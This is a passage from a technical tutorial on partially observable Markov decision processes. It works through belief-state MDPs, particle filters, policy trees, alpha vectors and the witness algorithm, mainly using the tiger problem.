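Storing only the more likely door would not be enough for the agent to act well. Beliefs of 0.85 and 0.995 both favour the left, but opening the right door loses 6.5 on average at the first and gains 9.4 at the second. The agent also could not update its memory correctly. If it has stored only "left" and then hears a sound on the right, the belief should fall to 0.5 if it had heard one sound before, but only to 0.970 if it had heard three. In the row of four squares, storing only the most likely square fails because squares 2 and 4 tie after the first move, and the goal lies in opposite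 directions from them.

### An MDP whose states are beliefs

The agent always has its belief to hand, even though it can't see the state. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore treat the POMDP as an MDP in which each possible belief counts as a state:

- The actions stay the same.
- The probability of moving from belief b to belief b′ under action a is the total probability of the observations that turn b into b′.
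- The reward is the average over the states the agent might be in: ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a).

From a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, the agent expects to hear it on the left again with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Listening therefore raises this belief to 0.970 with probability 0.745 and returns it to 0.5 with probability 0.255. An optimal policy for the MDP whose states are beliefs, together with a correct state estimator, is optimal for the original POMDP. Because there are infinitely many beliefs, a table can't hold a value for each one, as it can for each state of an ordinary MDP.

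### Does the agent profit from believing?

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that ρ does not encourage the agent to seek pleasant beliefs instead of pleasant states, even though it seems to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. The estimator uses a correct model, so the belief gives the true probability of each state and ρ is the true expected reward.

If the agent listens again, its two possible beliefs average 0.745 × 0.970 + 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.85, the same as its belief before listening. In any POMDP, the updated belief averaged over the possible observations equals the predicted belief. An agent with a correct model therefore can't raise its expected belief in good states by choosing what to observe, only by making those states more likely.

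The reply depends on the model being correct. Suppose listening is 85% accurate, but the agent's model has it as 95%, and the agent has two actions left. It listens once, and its belief that the tiger is behind one of the doors rises to 0.95. For its last action, it expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5 from opening the other door, so it does. Because it is right only 85% of the time, it actually averages −6.5. With a correct model, it would have listened again, for −1.

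The agent's policy is the best one for the belief it has, so the error comes entirely from the estimator. The agent doesn't discover this error from its penalties, because it updates its belief using only actions and observations, which don't include penalties unless the designer adds them.

With more time, the same agent would listen again before opening, because it estimates that a second sound is worth the small loss of reward, so the error does less damage. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, ran this case for 2,500 rounds per setting with an agent that planned four steps ahead and a rule that opening a door ends the round. With the correct accuracy of 85%, the agent picked the right door 99.6% of the time and averaged +5.36. When it assumed 95%, those figures fell to 97.0% and +3.92. This is about what one would expect if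 the agent opened a door after hearing two more sounds from one side than the other, instead of three. Assuming 70% barely mattered (99.4% and +5.20), because the agent only listened more than it needed to.

Underrating a sensor does less harm than overrating it, at least when listening carries a penalty of 1 and opening the wrong door a penalty of 100. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) ask how far the true observation probabilities can drift from the model before a fixed policy loses a given share of its value. Such drift is common in real machines, where calibration slips and sensors wear out. For a near-optimal policy in the tiger problem, an error of 0.003 in the probabilities can reduce the value by 5%, and an error of 0.047 can reduce it by 85%. The larger error corresponds to listening that is about 80% accurate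 instead of 85%.

The tiger problem is unusually sensitive to sensor error. In RockSample, another standard test, a rover checks rocks from a distance before deciding which to sample, and even the worst possible sensor error reduced its policy's value by only 35%. Kraske and colleagues also compare two policies for inspecting factory parts. One is designed for a measuring machine that is 99% accurate, and the other for a machine that is 90% accurate, so it needs more than one measurement per part. Both initially pass about one faulty part in a hundred, but the policy designed for the less accurate machine still works well with far more measurement error.

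Model errors can build up over several updates. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces the error in a belief to errors in O, errors in T, and error carried over from the previous belief. In the tiger example, the overconfident agent multiplies the odds by 19 for each agreeing sound instead of 5.7, so after three sounds it puts the odds at 6,859 to 1 when they should be 182 to 1. Opening a door removes this error, because the tiger moves and the belief returns to 0.5. In many other problems, the effect of old observations also fades, though more gradually, which helps planners such as the one in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022).

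The belief's sufficiency also depends on the model being right. Suppose the agent has heard ten sounds on the left and ten on the right. Its belief is 0.5, the same as if it had heard nothing. But if listening were 85% accurate, an even split over 20 sounds would happen only about once in 4,800 tries, so the full record is strong evidence that the model is wrong. The belief does not preserve that evidence. It is sufficient for inferring the state, given the model, but checking the model also requires the history.

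In a variant called the ρ-POMDP, designers deliberately give the agent an extra reward that depends on its belief, often for reducing its uncertainty. Cooper and Velasquez tested how much weight this bonus should have in a diagnosis task with 16 possible conditions, where each test subtracts 1 from the agent's score. An ordinary planner ran about 12 tests, was right 79% of the time and scored −14.3 on average. With a bonus weighted at 100, it ran about 27 tests and was right 99% of the time, but scored −17.4 on average. An agent rewarded only for information kept testing until it reached the limit of 200 and never gave a diagnosis. Cooper and Velasquez argue for a weight of exactly 1, which on this task gave almost the same results as no bonus. The bonus helped more in some other settings, where the agent had several kinds of test and planned further ahead.

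### Storing a belief when there are too many states

An exact update with a full transition table takes one multiplication for each pair of old and new states. For the mail-and-coffee robot's 400 states, that is 160,000 multiplications per step, which a computer handles easily. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states, so even storing the belief, with one probability per state, becomes difficult.

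One way to reduce the storage is to keep a factored belief, with a separate probability distribution for each feature. The mail-and-coffee robot would then need 12 numbers instead of 399: four for its location, four for the tidiness of the laboratory and one for each of the four yes-or-no facts. This form loses any dependence between features. If a robot knows that exactly one of two corridors is blocked, it can store a probability of 0.5 for each, but multiplying them gives a 25% chance that both are clear and a 25% chance that both are blocked. Even if two features start out independent, a single observation that depends on both can make them dependent.

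A Kalman filter's bell curve is also compact, but it can't have two peaks. Gupta and colleagues point out that this affects the choice of action, since an agent may need to look for more information when its belief has two peaks but not when it has one. A belief can also be a written description, as in one of the language-model agents that played the tiger problem.

#### Particle filters

A particle filter represents the belief by sample states, or particles. If 300 of 1,000 particles are in some state, the belief in that state is 0.3. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes an update, close to the exact one, in which the filter moves each particle at random according to T, weights it by O for the observation the agent received, and then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. In the row of four squares, 1,000 particles would start with about 333 on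 each non-goal square. After a move east, about 333 would be on the goal. The agent does not see the goal, so those particles get a weight of zero, and the filter draws 1,000 new particles from the remaining 667 or so.

A particle filter needs no list of states and can represent a belief of any shape, such as that the robot is on either the fourth floor or the seventh. Its accuracy depends on the number of particles. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (Tan and Xu, 2026) bounds the total loss of an agent that learns its model, tracks its belief with particles and plans from them. The bound has separate terms for model, particle and planning errors. Adding particles shrinks only the particle term, so it can't correct a wrong T or O.

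Particles can also miss the true state. If that state has a probability of 0.001 and the filter starts with 100 particles, there is about a 90% chance that none of them represents it. If no transition in T leads back to that state, later observations cannot restore it, whereas an exact belief would recover as evidence came in.

A related problem is degeneracy, in which a few particles end up with nearly all the weight. If one particle out of 100 has 90% of the weight and the rest share the remainder, the effective sample size is about 1.2 particles by the usual measure, one divided by the sum of the squared weights. Resampling counters this by dropping light particles and copying heavy ones, but the copies add no information until their random moves separate them.

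Degeneracy gets much worse as the number of features grows, because a particle has to match all of them. If an observation checks 20 yes-or-no facts and each particle has an even chance of matching each one, only about one particle in a million matches all 20.

#### Combining the two

*Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (Lee, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses particles only for the part of the state that needs them. A simulated robot searches a building for victims while mapping landmarks and tracking its own position. Given the robot's path, the landmarks are independent of one another. Each particle therefore holds one sampled path and, for each landmark, a bell curve over its location and a probability that a victim is there. Formulas update the bell curves and probabilities directly. Ten of these particles estimated the positions of the robot and landmarks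 more accurately than 10,000 ordinary ones. Each particle takes longer to update, but the filter needs so few that it is much more efficient overall.

This works only if the features left to the formulas are independent given the rest. Many robots store a map as a grid of cells, each with its own probability of containing an obstacle. A range sensor's reading depends jointly on all the cells along its beam, and a beam that crosses 20 cells has about a million possible combinations. Sampling each cell separately avoids that calculation, but Lee and colleagues warn that it can produce checkerboards of obstacles that no real building would have, and a planner that uses such maps may respond to obstacles that don't exist.

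Particles are awkward for the policy as well as the estimator, because a neural network usually expects a fixed list of numbers, while a particle set has no natural order and can vary in size. Gupta and colleagues compared several ways of converting particle sets into such lists on eight tasks, keeping the filter and the learning algorithm the same. The encodings that best preserved the belief were not always the best for control. Pretraining the encoder to predict something relevant to the task produced large gains on some tasks, but could hurt performance when the encoder discarded uncertainty that should have led the agent to seek more information.

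## The value recursion: policy trees and alpha vectors

An agent with a correct belief still has to choose an action, and no table can hold a value for every possible belief. But the agent has only finitely many plans when a finite number of steps remain. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore compute the value of each plan and use the belief to choose among them.

### Policy trees

With one step to go, a plan is a single action, and with two steps to go, it is an action followed by a second action that may depend on the observation in between. A policy tree extends this to t steps. The root holds the first action, and each possible observation has a branch leading to a subtree, which is a complete plan for the remaining t − 1 steps. The agent takes the action at the root, follows the branch for what it observes, and does the same in the subtree.

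One two-step policy tree for the tiger problem is to listen first, then open the right door if the sound comes from the left and listen again if it comes from the right.

A tree has a definite value in each state, even though the agent doesn't know which state it is in. Let a be the action at the root of tree p, and let pₒ be the subtree for observation o. The value of following p from state s is

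V(p, s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Σₒ O(s′, a, o) V(pₒ, s′)

This is the recursion for an MDP, except that it uses the tree's action instead of the best one and also averages over the observations the agent might receive. Each observation selects a subtree that is one step shorter, so the planner has already computed its value from s′. The value of a one-step tree is just the immediate reward.

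In the listening tree above, with no discount, the agent first loses 1 for listening. If the tiger is on the left, it hears correctly with probability 0.85 and collects 10, and otherwise listens again and loses another 1. The expected total is −1 + 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 1 = 7.35. If the tiger is on the right, the agent opens the tiger's door with probability 0.15 and loses 100, and otherwise listens again, so the expected total is −1 − 0.15 × 100 − 0.85 × 1 = −16.85.

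A policy tree that is good from one belief may be poor from another. *Exact Belief State Planning*, a 2022 textbook chapter, illustrates this with a baby that may or may not be hungry. In one three-step plan, the carer ignores the baby at first, then feeds it if it cries and ignores it if it is quiet. This plan isn't better at every belief than always feeding or always ignoring, because a carer who is nearly sure whether the baby is hungry has little reason to wait for evidence.

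### Alpha vectors

The alpha vector of a tree is the list of its values, one for each state. With the entry for "tiger on the left" first, the listening tree has the alpha vector (7.35, −16.85). An agent with belief b expects the average of these values, weighted by its belief:

V(p, b) = Σₛ b(s) V(p, s) = b · αₚ

The last expression is the dot product of the belief and the alpha vector. At a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, the listening tree is worth 0.85 × 7.35 − 0.15 × 16.85 = 3.72. The best value the agent can get with t steps to go is that of the best tree at its belief:

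Vₜ(b) = maxₚ b · αₚ

With one step to go, the tiger problem has three trees. Opening the left door has the vector (−100, 10), listening has (−1, −1), and opening the right door has (10, −100). Let b now stand for the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door is worth 110b − 100, which exceeds −1 only when b is above 0.9. By symmetry, the agent opens the left door only when b is below 0.1, and it listens in between.

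On a graph with b along the bottom, each tree is a straight line, and V₁ is the upper edge of the three lines. It falls from 10 at b = 0 to −1 at b = 0.1, stays flat until b = 0.9 and climbs back to 10 at b = 1. With three states, the possible beliefs form a triangle, each tree is a flat plane above it, and the best value is the upper surface of all the planes. The same construction works for more states, in more dimensions. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* showed in 1973 that the function is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of flat pieces, and convex, meaning that it never bulges upwards.

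A tree's value is linear in the belief even though the belief update is not. The update divides by the probability of the observation, which itself depends on the belief. But when the planner averages over observations, it multiplies by the same probability, and the two cancel. If the agent listens at belief b and hears the tiger on the left, its new belief is 0.85b divided by the probability of that sound. Suppose it then follows a subtree with the vector (x, y). The subtree's value, weighted by the probability of the sound, is 0.85bx + 0.15(1 − b)y, which is linear in b.

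The same cancellation happens at every step, so if Vₜ₋₁ is the upper surface of finitely many planes, Vₜ is too. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives this as a theorem for any piecewise linear and convex starting function. A designer can therefore start from values assigned to the states in which a run ends, instead of from zero.

An alpha vector lists values by state, so the planner doesn't have to commit to a starting belief. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, use this when experts disagree about the model, for example in protecting an endangered bird. They make the choice between the experts' models part of the hidden state and look for the policy with the best worst case. Similarly, in the tiger problem, someone who had no idea how the tiger was placed could compare the lowest entry of each vector.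 With two steps to go, the worst-case value is −16.85 for the listening tree and −2 for listening twice.

### Convexity and the value of information

The surface is convex because each tree's value is linear in the belief. At an equal mixture of two beliefs, the value of the best tree is the average of that tree's values at the two beliefs. The best tree at each of those beliefs does at least as well there, so the optimal value at the mixture is no higher than the average of the optimal values at the two beliefs.

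In the tiger problem, a belief of 0.5 is an equal mixture of certainty that the tiger is on the left and certainty that it is on the right. With one step to go, an agent that is certain gets 10 and an agent at 0.5 gets −1, so being told where the tiger is would be worth 11 to the agent at 0.5.

Hearing one sound is worth nothing because it doesn't change the decision. It moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.85 or 0.15, and at both the best last action is still to listen, for −1. Two sounds agree with probability 0.745, which moves the belief to 0.970 or 0.030. The agent then opens the door the sounds did not come from, which contributes 0.7225 × 10 − 0.0225 × 100 = 4.975 to the average. The sounds disagree with probability 0.255, which returns the belief to 0.5. The agent then listens, which contributes −0.255. The total is 4.72, so two sounds are worth 4.72 − (−1) = 5.72.

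The first sound has no value by itself because V₁ is flat between 0.1 and 0.9. Information has value only when it can move the agent's belief from one flat piece of the surface to another. A planner that valued sounds one at a time would assign zero to the first and might never listen for the second. The tree recursion avoids this mistake because it evaluates whole plans.

Listening twice gives a reward of −2 but raises the expected reward of the last step by 5.72. An agent with three undiscounted steps and an even belief therefore does best to listen twice and then choose its last action from its updated belief, for an expected total of −2 + 4.72 = 2.72.

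Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, define the value of information for a given number of remaining steps as the difference between the best value for an agent that uses its observations and the best value for an agent that ignores them. The difference can't be negative, by Jensen's inequality, which is the general form of the averaging argument above. In the tiger problem with an even belief and two steps to go, both agents do best to listen twice, for a value of −2, so the difference is zero. With three steps to go, the agent that ignores its observations still does best to listen every time, for a value of −3, and the difference is 5.72. Laouar and colleagues use such differences to decide where a planner should branch on observations and where it can skip doing so.

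The guarantee that observations never lower expected value holds only if the agent's model is correct, which is why the agent that overestimated the accuracy of its hearing did worse by acting on a single sound.

Convexity also doesn't mean that the most uncertain belief is always the worst. Suppose the robot with two rooms can't see which room it is in. On its last step, working is the best action in both rooms, earning 1 in room A and 3 in room B, so its value as a function of belief is a straight line from 1 to 3. A robot that is sure it is in A expects less than one that thinks both rooms equally likely, and more information would not raise the expected reward of either. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the usual bowl shape can be tipped on its side or reduced to a single plane.

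### How many trees there are

With two possible observations, a t-step policy tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵗ⁻¹ = 2ᵗ − 1 nodes. Each node can hold any of the tiger problem's three actions, so there are 3^(2ᵗ − 1) possible trees. For ten steps, this number has 489 digits.

A planner doesn't have to build every policy tree. Kaelbling and colleagues call a tree useful if it is needed to represent the upper surface of the trees' value functions. The values of the other trees never rise above the surface formed by the useful ones, so removing them doesn't change it. A planner can identify the trees to remove by solving linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

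Once the planner knows the useful trees for t − 1 steps, it can build t-step trees using only those as subtrees. If a t-step tree contains a subtree that is not useful, some useful tree is at least as good at the belief the agent has when it reaches that subtree, so swapping it in can't lower the value. The number of candidates at step t is then the number of actions multiplied by the number of useful (t − 1)-step trees raised to the power of the number of observations. For the tiger problem this is 3 × 3² = 27 at step two and 3 × 5² = 75 at step three.

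| Steps to go | All trees | Candidates built on useful subtrees | Useful trees, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 75 | 7 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 147 | 5 |

The number of useful trees can fall as the horizon grows, as it does here between three and four steps. In *POMDP Value Iteration Example*, a tutorial on a problem with two states, two actions and three observations, the value function has four pieces at two steps and a simpler shape at three. In the hungry baby problem, only two of the 27 two-step plans survive, which leaves 3 × 2² = 12 candidates at step three. Such savings are not guaranteed, because in principle every tree could be best for some belief, though Kaelbling and colleagues report that this seems to be rare.

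### The tiger problem with two steps to go

With two steps to go and no discount, nine of the 27 trees start by listening and 18 by opening a door. Opening a door returns the agent to an even belief with one step left, where its best action is to listen. The best tree that starts by opening the right-hand door therefore has the vector (10 − 1, −100 − 1) = (9, −101).

Five vectors make up the upper surface. The table shows the trees that the 1998 paper assigns to them.

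| Belief that the tiger is on the left | First action | After a sound on the left | After a sound on the right | Alpha vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | listen | open left | open left | (−101, 9) |
| 0.02 to 0.39 | listen | listen | open left | (−16.85, 7.35) |
| 0.39 to 0.61 | listen | listen | listen | (−2, −2) |
| 0.61 to 0.98 | listen | open right | listen | (7.35, −16.85) |
| 0.98 to 1 | listen | open right | open right | (9, −101) |

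The borders are the beliefs at which two neighbouring vectors have the same value. For example, 24.2b − 16.85 = −2 gives b = 0.614, and 24.2b − 16.85 = 110b − 101 gives b = 0.981. From each border, hearing the tiger on one particular side moves the agent exactly to a border of the one-step problem. An agent at 0.614 that hears the tiger on the left moves to 0.9, where it is indifferent between opening the right door and listening. An agent at 0.981 that hears the tiger on the right also moves to 0.9. Within each region, the agent's choice after a given sound is the same at every belief.

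Some natural trees are not on the list. "Listen, then open the door away from the sound" has the vector (−7.5, −7.5), which is worse in both states than listening twice.

Kaelbling and colleagues find it surprising that this policy never opens a door with two steps to go, however sure the agent is. They explain that opening a door resets the tiger and leaves the agent with nothing useful to do on its last step, so the agent does better to listen first and make a more informed decision.

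That explanation fits beliefs between 0.61 and 0.98, where the agent's last action depends on the sound, but not beliefs above 0.98, where the agent opens the right door whatever it hears. Calculated from the paper's rewards, "listen, then open the right door regardless" has the vector (−1 + 10, −1 − 100) = (9, −101), the same as "open the right door, then listen". Both trees collect the same two rewards in opposite order, and without a discount the order makes no difference. Opening the right door at once is therefore equally good at these beliefs, and the finding that the agent never opens a door with two steps left depends on the paper breaking the tie in favour of listening.

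### What a discount changes

Any discount factor below 1 breaks the tie. At γ = 0.95, "open the right door, then listen" has the vector (10 − 0.95, −100 − 0.95) = (9.05, −100.95). "Listen, then open the right door regardless" has (−1 + 9.5, −1 − 95) = (8.5, −96). The first is better whenever b is above 0.9, because the expected reward for opening the door is then greater than the −1 for listening, and discounting favors taking the larger reward first.

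The second tree is now useless because at every belief one of two other trees is better, although no single tree is better in both states. One of the two opens at once, and it loses more than the second tree if the tiger is on the right. The other opens the right door only after a sound on the left. It has the vector (6.93, −16.06), and it gains less than the second tree if the tiger is on the left.

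At γ = 0.95, opening the right door beats the best listening tree when b is above about 0.976. For a general discount factor, equating the two vectors gives the border

b = (99 − 14.85γ) / (110 − 24.2γ)

| γ | Open the right door, then listen | Listen, then open right only after a sound on the left | Opening is best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, −101) | (7.35, −16.85) | 0.981 (a tie with listening first) |
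| 0.95 | (9.05, −100.95) | (6.93, −16.06) | 0.976 |
| 0.75 | (9.25, −100.75) | (5.26, −12.89) | 0.957 |

At γ = 0 the border is 0.9, the same as with one step to go. The border between listening twice and the tree in the third column is 0.614 for every γ above zero, because those two trees share their first action and differ only in the last step.

This small shift can change what the agent does after a plausible run of sounds. Two sounds from the left raise an even belief that the tiger is there to 0.970. With two steps left, an agent with γ = 0.95 still listens, while one with γ = 0.75 opens the right door. The choice switches at about γ = 0.89.

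*Pomdp* (Hahsler and Cassandra, 2025), a paper on a software package for solving these models, gives the exact vectors for γ = 0.75 and four steps. Its vectors for two steps to go agree with the last row of the table, and opening a door is best at the extreme beliefs. With one, two, three and four steps to go, the solution has three, five, nine and nine useful trees, compared with three, five, seven and five in the undiscounted problem.

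### Three and four steps to go

With three undiscounted steps to go, the 1998 paper again reports only trees that start by listening, and opening a door at once again ties with one of them. Opening the right-hand door at once leaves an even belief and two steps, which are worth −2, so the vector is (8, −102). Listening first and then opening the right-hand door regardless leaves an even belief and one step, worth −1, so the vector is (−1 + 10 − 1, −1 − 100 − 1), which is the same. These two trees are tied for best only at beliefs above 0.997. Below that, the agent strictly prefers to listen.

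With four steps to go, opening a door is strictly better than listening at some beliefs, even without a discount. A door resets the problem, so what it is worth depends on how much the agent can do with the steps that remain:

- After opening with two steps to go, the agent has one step left, worth −1.
- After opening with three steps to go, it has two steps left, worth −2.
- After opening with four steps to go, it has three steps left, worth 2.72.

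Opening a door now leaves three steps, enough to listen twice and act on the result, so the new round has positive expected value. Opening the right door now has the vector (12.72, −97.28). Listening first and then opening it regardless of the sound has the vector (7, −103), which is worse by 5.72 in both states. The relevant comparison is with a tree that listens and uses the sound, which has the vector (6.00, −3.26). Opening the right door is better than this tree when the belief that the tiger is on the left exceeds 0.933. By symmetry, the agent opens the left door when that belief is below 0.067.

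An agent that starts with an even belief and six steps listens twice. If the sounds match, its belief that the tiger is behind the indicated door is 0.970, and it opens the other door with four steps left. An agent that starts with the same belief but only four steps has two left after two matching sounds. Listening again is then worth 6.62 and opening the other door 5.68, so it listens a third time. It opens a door on its last step only if all three sounds agreed.

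That plan is worth 2.42, less than the 2.72 the agent could expect with three steps. The extra step gives it a third sound but also another penalty of 1. A longer horizon can be worth less because the agent must act on every step and has no way to wait without a penalty.

With a strong discount, the agent is less patient. In Hahsler and Cassandra's solution for γ = 0.75, an agent that starts from an even belief with four steps opens a door after two matching sounds, with two steps to go. It never opens a door on the last step, because it can't be sure enough by then. Its expected total reward is 0.48. Starting from a 99% belief that the tiger is on the left, the agent opens the right door immediately, and its expected total reward is 9.58.

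### Why an infinite horizon can need infinitely many planes

As the number of steps grows, the discounted value Vₜ approaches the infinite-horizon value V*. V* is also convex, because each Vₜ satisfies the inequality that defines convexity, and that inequality still holds in the limit. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) uses the same reasoning to show that the highest probability of ever reaching a given set of states is convex in the belief.

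Each Vₜ has finitely many flat pieces, but the number can grow with t, so the limit V* may have infinitely many. Similarly, polygons with more and more sides can approach a circle, which has no flat sides.

An inspection problem shows how this happens. An inspector must decide whether to release a machine that may have a hidden fault. The reward is 10 for releasing a sound machine, −100 for releasing a faulty one, and −1 for each test. A test finds an existing fault half the time, and finding it ends the task with no further reward. The discount factor is 0.95.

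Apart from testing forever, the only possible plans are to test up to n times and release the machine if no test finds a fault. Such a plan is worth 30 × 0.95ⁿ − 20 if the machine is sound and about −1.9 − 98.1 × 0.475ⁿ if it is faulty. Testing up to n + 1 times is therefore better than testing up to n times when the odds of a fault are above 0.029 × 2ⁿ. The inspector should release the machine at once if the odds are below 0.029, test it once if they are between 0.029 and 0.058, and test it up to twice if they are between 0.058 and 0.117, with one more test for each further doubling of the odds.

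Every number of tests is best for some range of beliefs, so V* has infinitely many pieces, which crowd together where the inspector is nearly certain that the machine is faulty. With t steps to go, the inspector can make at most t tests, so Vₜ has finitely many pieces.

In some problems, the infinite-horizon value has only finitely many pieces. Kaelbling and colleagues report this for the discounted tiger problem. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978), Edward Sondik identified a class of policies whose values have this property and called them finitely transient.

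Even when V* has infinitely many pieces, a finite number can come as close to it as the designer wants, as Hansen notes in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* when summarising Sondik's results. In the inspection problem, the plans with up to 30 tests are optimal until the odds of a fault reach about 31 million to one. Beyond that, stopping at 30 tests loses less than a ten-millionth of a point.

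## Pruning the vectors, and how hard exact planning is

The value recursion stays manageable only if the planner discards useless trees at every step. It should keep a tree only if the tree's alpha vector is the best one at some belief. There are infinitely many beliefs, but a single linear program can check a tree against all of them.

Let α be the vector in question and V the set of the other vectors. The program looks for the belief b at which α has the largest lead, δ, over its strongest competitor:

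- maximise δ
- subject to b · α − b · α′ ≥ δ for every α′ in V
- with b(s) ≥ 0 for every state s, and Σₛ b(s) = 1.

If the largest possible δ is positive, α is the best vector at the belief the program returns, so the planner keeps it. Otherwise, at every belief some other vector is at least as good as α, so the planner prunes α.

In the tiger problem with two undiscounted steps to go, listening twice has the vector (−2, −2). Its strongest competitors near an even belief are (7.35, −16.85) and (−16.85, 7.35). At b = 0.5 both competitors are worth −4.75, so listening twice leads by 2.75 and the planner keeps it. The tree that listens and then opens the door away from the sound has the vector (−7.5, −7.5). The largest δ the linear program finds for it is −5.5, so the planner prunes it.

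A simpler test would prune a vector only when a single other vector is at least as good in every state, but it would keep some useless trees. At γ = 0.95, it keeps "listen, then open the right door regardless" because it takes two other vectors to beat that tree at every belief. The linear program shows that the tree comes closest to the best of the other vectors at b = 0.976, where its value is still 0.42 lower.

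Edward Sondik's original pruning method compares each vector with all the others. Lark and White found a much faster method, which builds up a set of useful vectors, starting from none, and compares each candidate only with that set. When a candidate beats every vector in the set at some belief, the method adds whichever candidate is best at that belief. Each comparison is a linear program, which stays small because useless vectors are never added to the set.

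### Exhaustive enumeration

The simplest exact method, which Kaelbling and colleagues call exhaustive enumeration, builds every candidate tree whose subtrees are all useful, then prunes the set by solving one linear program per candidate. With |A| actions, |Ω| observations and |V| useful subtrees, there are |A||V|^|Ω| candidates.

The tiger problem has few candidates because it has only two observations. If the agent could hear 15 different sounds instead, and five subtrees were useful, there would be 3 × 5¹⁵, or about 92 billion, candidates, even if only a few survived pruning.

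Ideally a planner would build the useful trees directly, in time polynomial in the number of states, actions, observations, old useful trees and new useful trees. Kaelbling and colleagues report that such an algorithm would prove that NP = RP, meaning that fast randomised programs can solve every problem in NP. Few researchers believe this equality holds, so the witness algorithm has a slightly easier goal.

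### The witness algorithm

For each action a, the witness algorithm finds the useful trees among those that begin with a. It then pools the sets for all the actions and prunes the pool. The difficult step is finding the set for a single action, which the algorithm builds one tree at a time.

Let U be the set of trees found so far for action a. It is easy to check whether U lacks a better tree for a given belief. The planner works out the updated belief for each observation, picks the best subtree for each updated belief, and joins these subtrees under a. The result is the best tree that starts with a at the original belief. If it is worth more there than every tree in U, the original belief is a witness, meaning evidence that U is incomplete. The value of a computed from U can be too low but never too high, because every tree in U is a plan the agent could carry out.

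The planner can't check every belief this way or list every tree. It doesn't have to, because a theorem shows that if U is incomplete, the planner can always find a witness by changing one subtree of one tree already in U. More exactly, there is a tree p in U, an observation o and a useful subtree p′ such that replacing p's subtree after o with p′ gives a tree that beats every tree in U at some belief.

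To prove this, suppose U lacks a useful tree p*, and pick a belief b where p* beats everything in U. Let p be the best tree in U at b. Both trees begin with the same action, so they earn the same immediate reward, and the rest of each tree's value is a sum with one term for each observation. Since p* has the larger total, at least one of its terms must be larger than the matching term for p. Replacing p's subtree for that observation with the one from p* gives a tree worth more than p at b, and therefore more than every tree in U there.

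This reduces the search enormously. With 15 observations and five useful subtrees, a tree has 15 × 4 = 60 neighbours that differ from it in one subtree, while there are about 30 billion trees for each action. The algorithm keeps the neighbours it still has to test on a list, which Kaelbling and colleagues call the agenda:

1. Start with U empty and any one useful tree on the agenda.
2. Take a tree from the agenda and use the linear program to look for a belief at which it beats every tree in U.
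3. If there is one, find the best tree for that belief and add it to U. Put the new tree's neighbours on the agenda, and leave the tested tree there too, because it may still be useful elsewhere.
4. If there is none, drop the tested tree.
5. Stop when the agenda is empty.

The planner never needs to retest a tree it drops, because U only grows. When the agenda is empty, no neighbour of any tree in U beats U at any belief, so by the theorem U is complete.

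### The tiger's listening action

With two undiscounted steps to go, a tree that begins by listening must also specify what to do after a sound on the left and after a sound on the right. We can write these two actions as a pair, so that (open right, listen) means opening the right door after a sound on the left and listening again after a sound on the right. There are nine such trees.

The best of them at an even belief is (listen, listen), so it goes into U first. Its four neighbours go on the agenda. The table shows the tests that add a tree.

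| Tree tested | Belief found (tiger on the left) | Lead over U | Tree added to U | Its vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (open right, listen) | 1 | 9.35 | (open right, open right) | (9, −101) |
| (open right, listen) | 0.9 | 6.93 | (open right, listen) | (7.35, −16.85) |
| (open left, listen) | 0 | 1.65 | (open left, open left) | (−101, 9) |
| (listen, open left) | 0.1 | 6.93 | (listen, open left) | (−16.85, 7.35) |

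In the first row, the linear program finds that (open right, listen) has its largest advantage over U when the agent is certain that the tiger is on the left. With that belief, the agent should open the right door whatever it hears, so the algorithm adds the tree that does this. The algorithm keeps the tested tree on the agenda and adds it on the next try.

The tree in the third row, (open left, listen), opens the left door after a sound on the left. That is a very poor choice, and the tree is not the best one at any belief. It still beats the incomplete U when the tiger is certainly on the right, so the algorithm uses that belief to find a tree that belongs in the set. After the fourth row, no tree left on the agenda beats U at any belief, and the algorithm stops with five trees.

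Each door-opening action adds one useful tree, so the pool holds seven. The two added trees tie with (open right, open right) and (open left, open left), so pruning leaves the five vectors from the previous section.

The witness algorithm solves about a dozen linear programs in this run, while testing every listening tree takes only nine, so brute force is faster on a problem this small.

### What the witness algorithm guarantees

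If the complete set for an action has |Q| trees, the algorithm solves at most 1 + |Q|(1 + |Ω|(|V| − 1)) linear programs for it. This bound is 26 for the tiger's listening action. With 15 observations, five useful subtrees and a complete set of 20 trees, the bound is 1,221, compared with 30 billion for enumeration. One sweep of value iteration therefore takes time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and old useful trees, and in the total size of the complete sets for all the actions.

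The guarantee covers one sweep, and the sets can still grow from sweep to sweep. It also depends on the number of trees useful for each action, which can be much larger than the number useful overall. Suppose the tiger agent had a second way to listen, equally accurate but with a penalty of 50 instead of 1. The agent should never use it, but the witness algorithm would still find all five of its trees, and pruning would then remove them. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this waste is exponential in some families of problems, which have few states and few useful trees overall but a huge number that are useful for one action. They write that this seems rare in practice.

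### Other exact methods

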